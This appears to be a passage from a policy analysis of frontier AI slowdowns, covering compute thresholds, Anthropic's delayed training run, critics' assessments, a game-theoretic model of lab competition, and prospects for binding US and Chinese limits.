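Belfield warns that the plan would work less well if better methods let developers train strong models with less computing power, and this has partly happened. When Belfield wrote, the usual threshold for extra scrutiny was 10²⁶ FLOP. By Epoch AI's estimates, training Kimi K2.5 used less than 6 percent of that, yet the model scored close to others that used many times more. A threshold based on computing power could therefore restrain the leaders but miss a developer a few months behind them. Regulators could measure capability instead, but they would often learn the result only after training, when a thief could already steal the model.

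### Anthropic slows down alone

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model from November 2026 to at least January tests whether one lab among several can show restraint. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. By that reasoning, a much longer delay could put Anthropic behind its American competitors.

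In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) calls Amodei's plans a step in the right direction but thinks they do not go far enough. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious about negotiating a slowdown. Anthropic's delay probably postpones dangerous AI by less than six weeks, because the company is continuing smaller-scale research and its competitors have no obligation to wait.

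Gan's model gives a similar result, though for much stronger restraint. If one of three labs slowed to the pace that a common rule would set for all three, the others would cut the share of their computing used for research from 50 to 35 percent. The risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction if the rule bound all three. The rivals' response depends on how large the prize is compared with the rest of their business, and if it is small enough, they speed up instead.

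Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for research on more capable successors for the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short, since the waits would total only 84 days over the six further model generations he imagines. Amodei presents the 14-day wait as an experiment and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days from every frontier lab.

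Outsiders cannot easily check such promises. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. The post accepts that some kind of delay happened, because Anthropic had described it to investors in October and lying to them carries legal risk. It also cites Amodei's statement that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding back Mythos from February to June. A lab can evidently still show restraint under competition, but it gives up more by doing so.

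### Would shared limits hold?

A few hours after Anthropic announced its delay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants regulators to block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match. Anthropic's delay restrains only one company, and both ideas address this main weakness. But Amodei doesn't propose specific thresholds, and labs that agree on the principle could still disagree about where to set them.

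According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei thinks such limits have to be compulsory, because a single company that ignored them could endanger everyone. Gan also concludes that a voluntary pledge would not be enough, since each lab could gain by speeding up while the others kept their word. The problem grows with the number of labs. If each had a 5 percent chance of breaking the limit in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one violation would be 14 percent with three labs and 34 percent with eight. Inspectors would also have more labs to watch, though rivals would have a strong interest in reporting violations.

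Of the eight companies near the frontier, American law could bind the five American ones but not the three Chinese ones. If Chinese labs catch up partly by training on American models' answers, slower American progress would slow them too, but it would not stop them. American labs are rarely more than a year ahead, and Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development. On this view, even a merger of all the American labs would not provide enough time without an agreement with China.

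Such an agreement would need the consent of two governments instead of eight companies, if each government could control its own labs. But either government could block it. Alberto reports that in September President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", while China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed Amodei's proposal as a "Cold War playbook".
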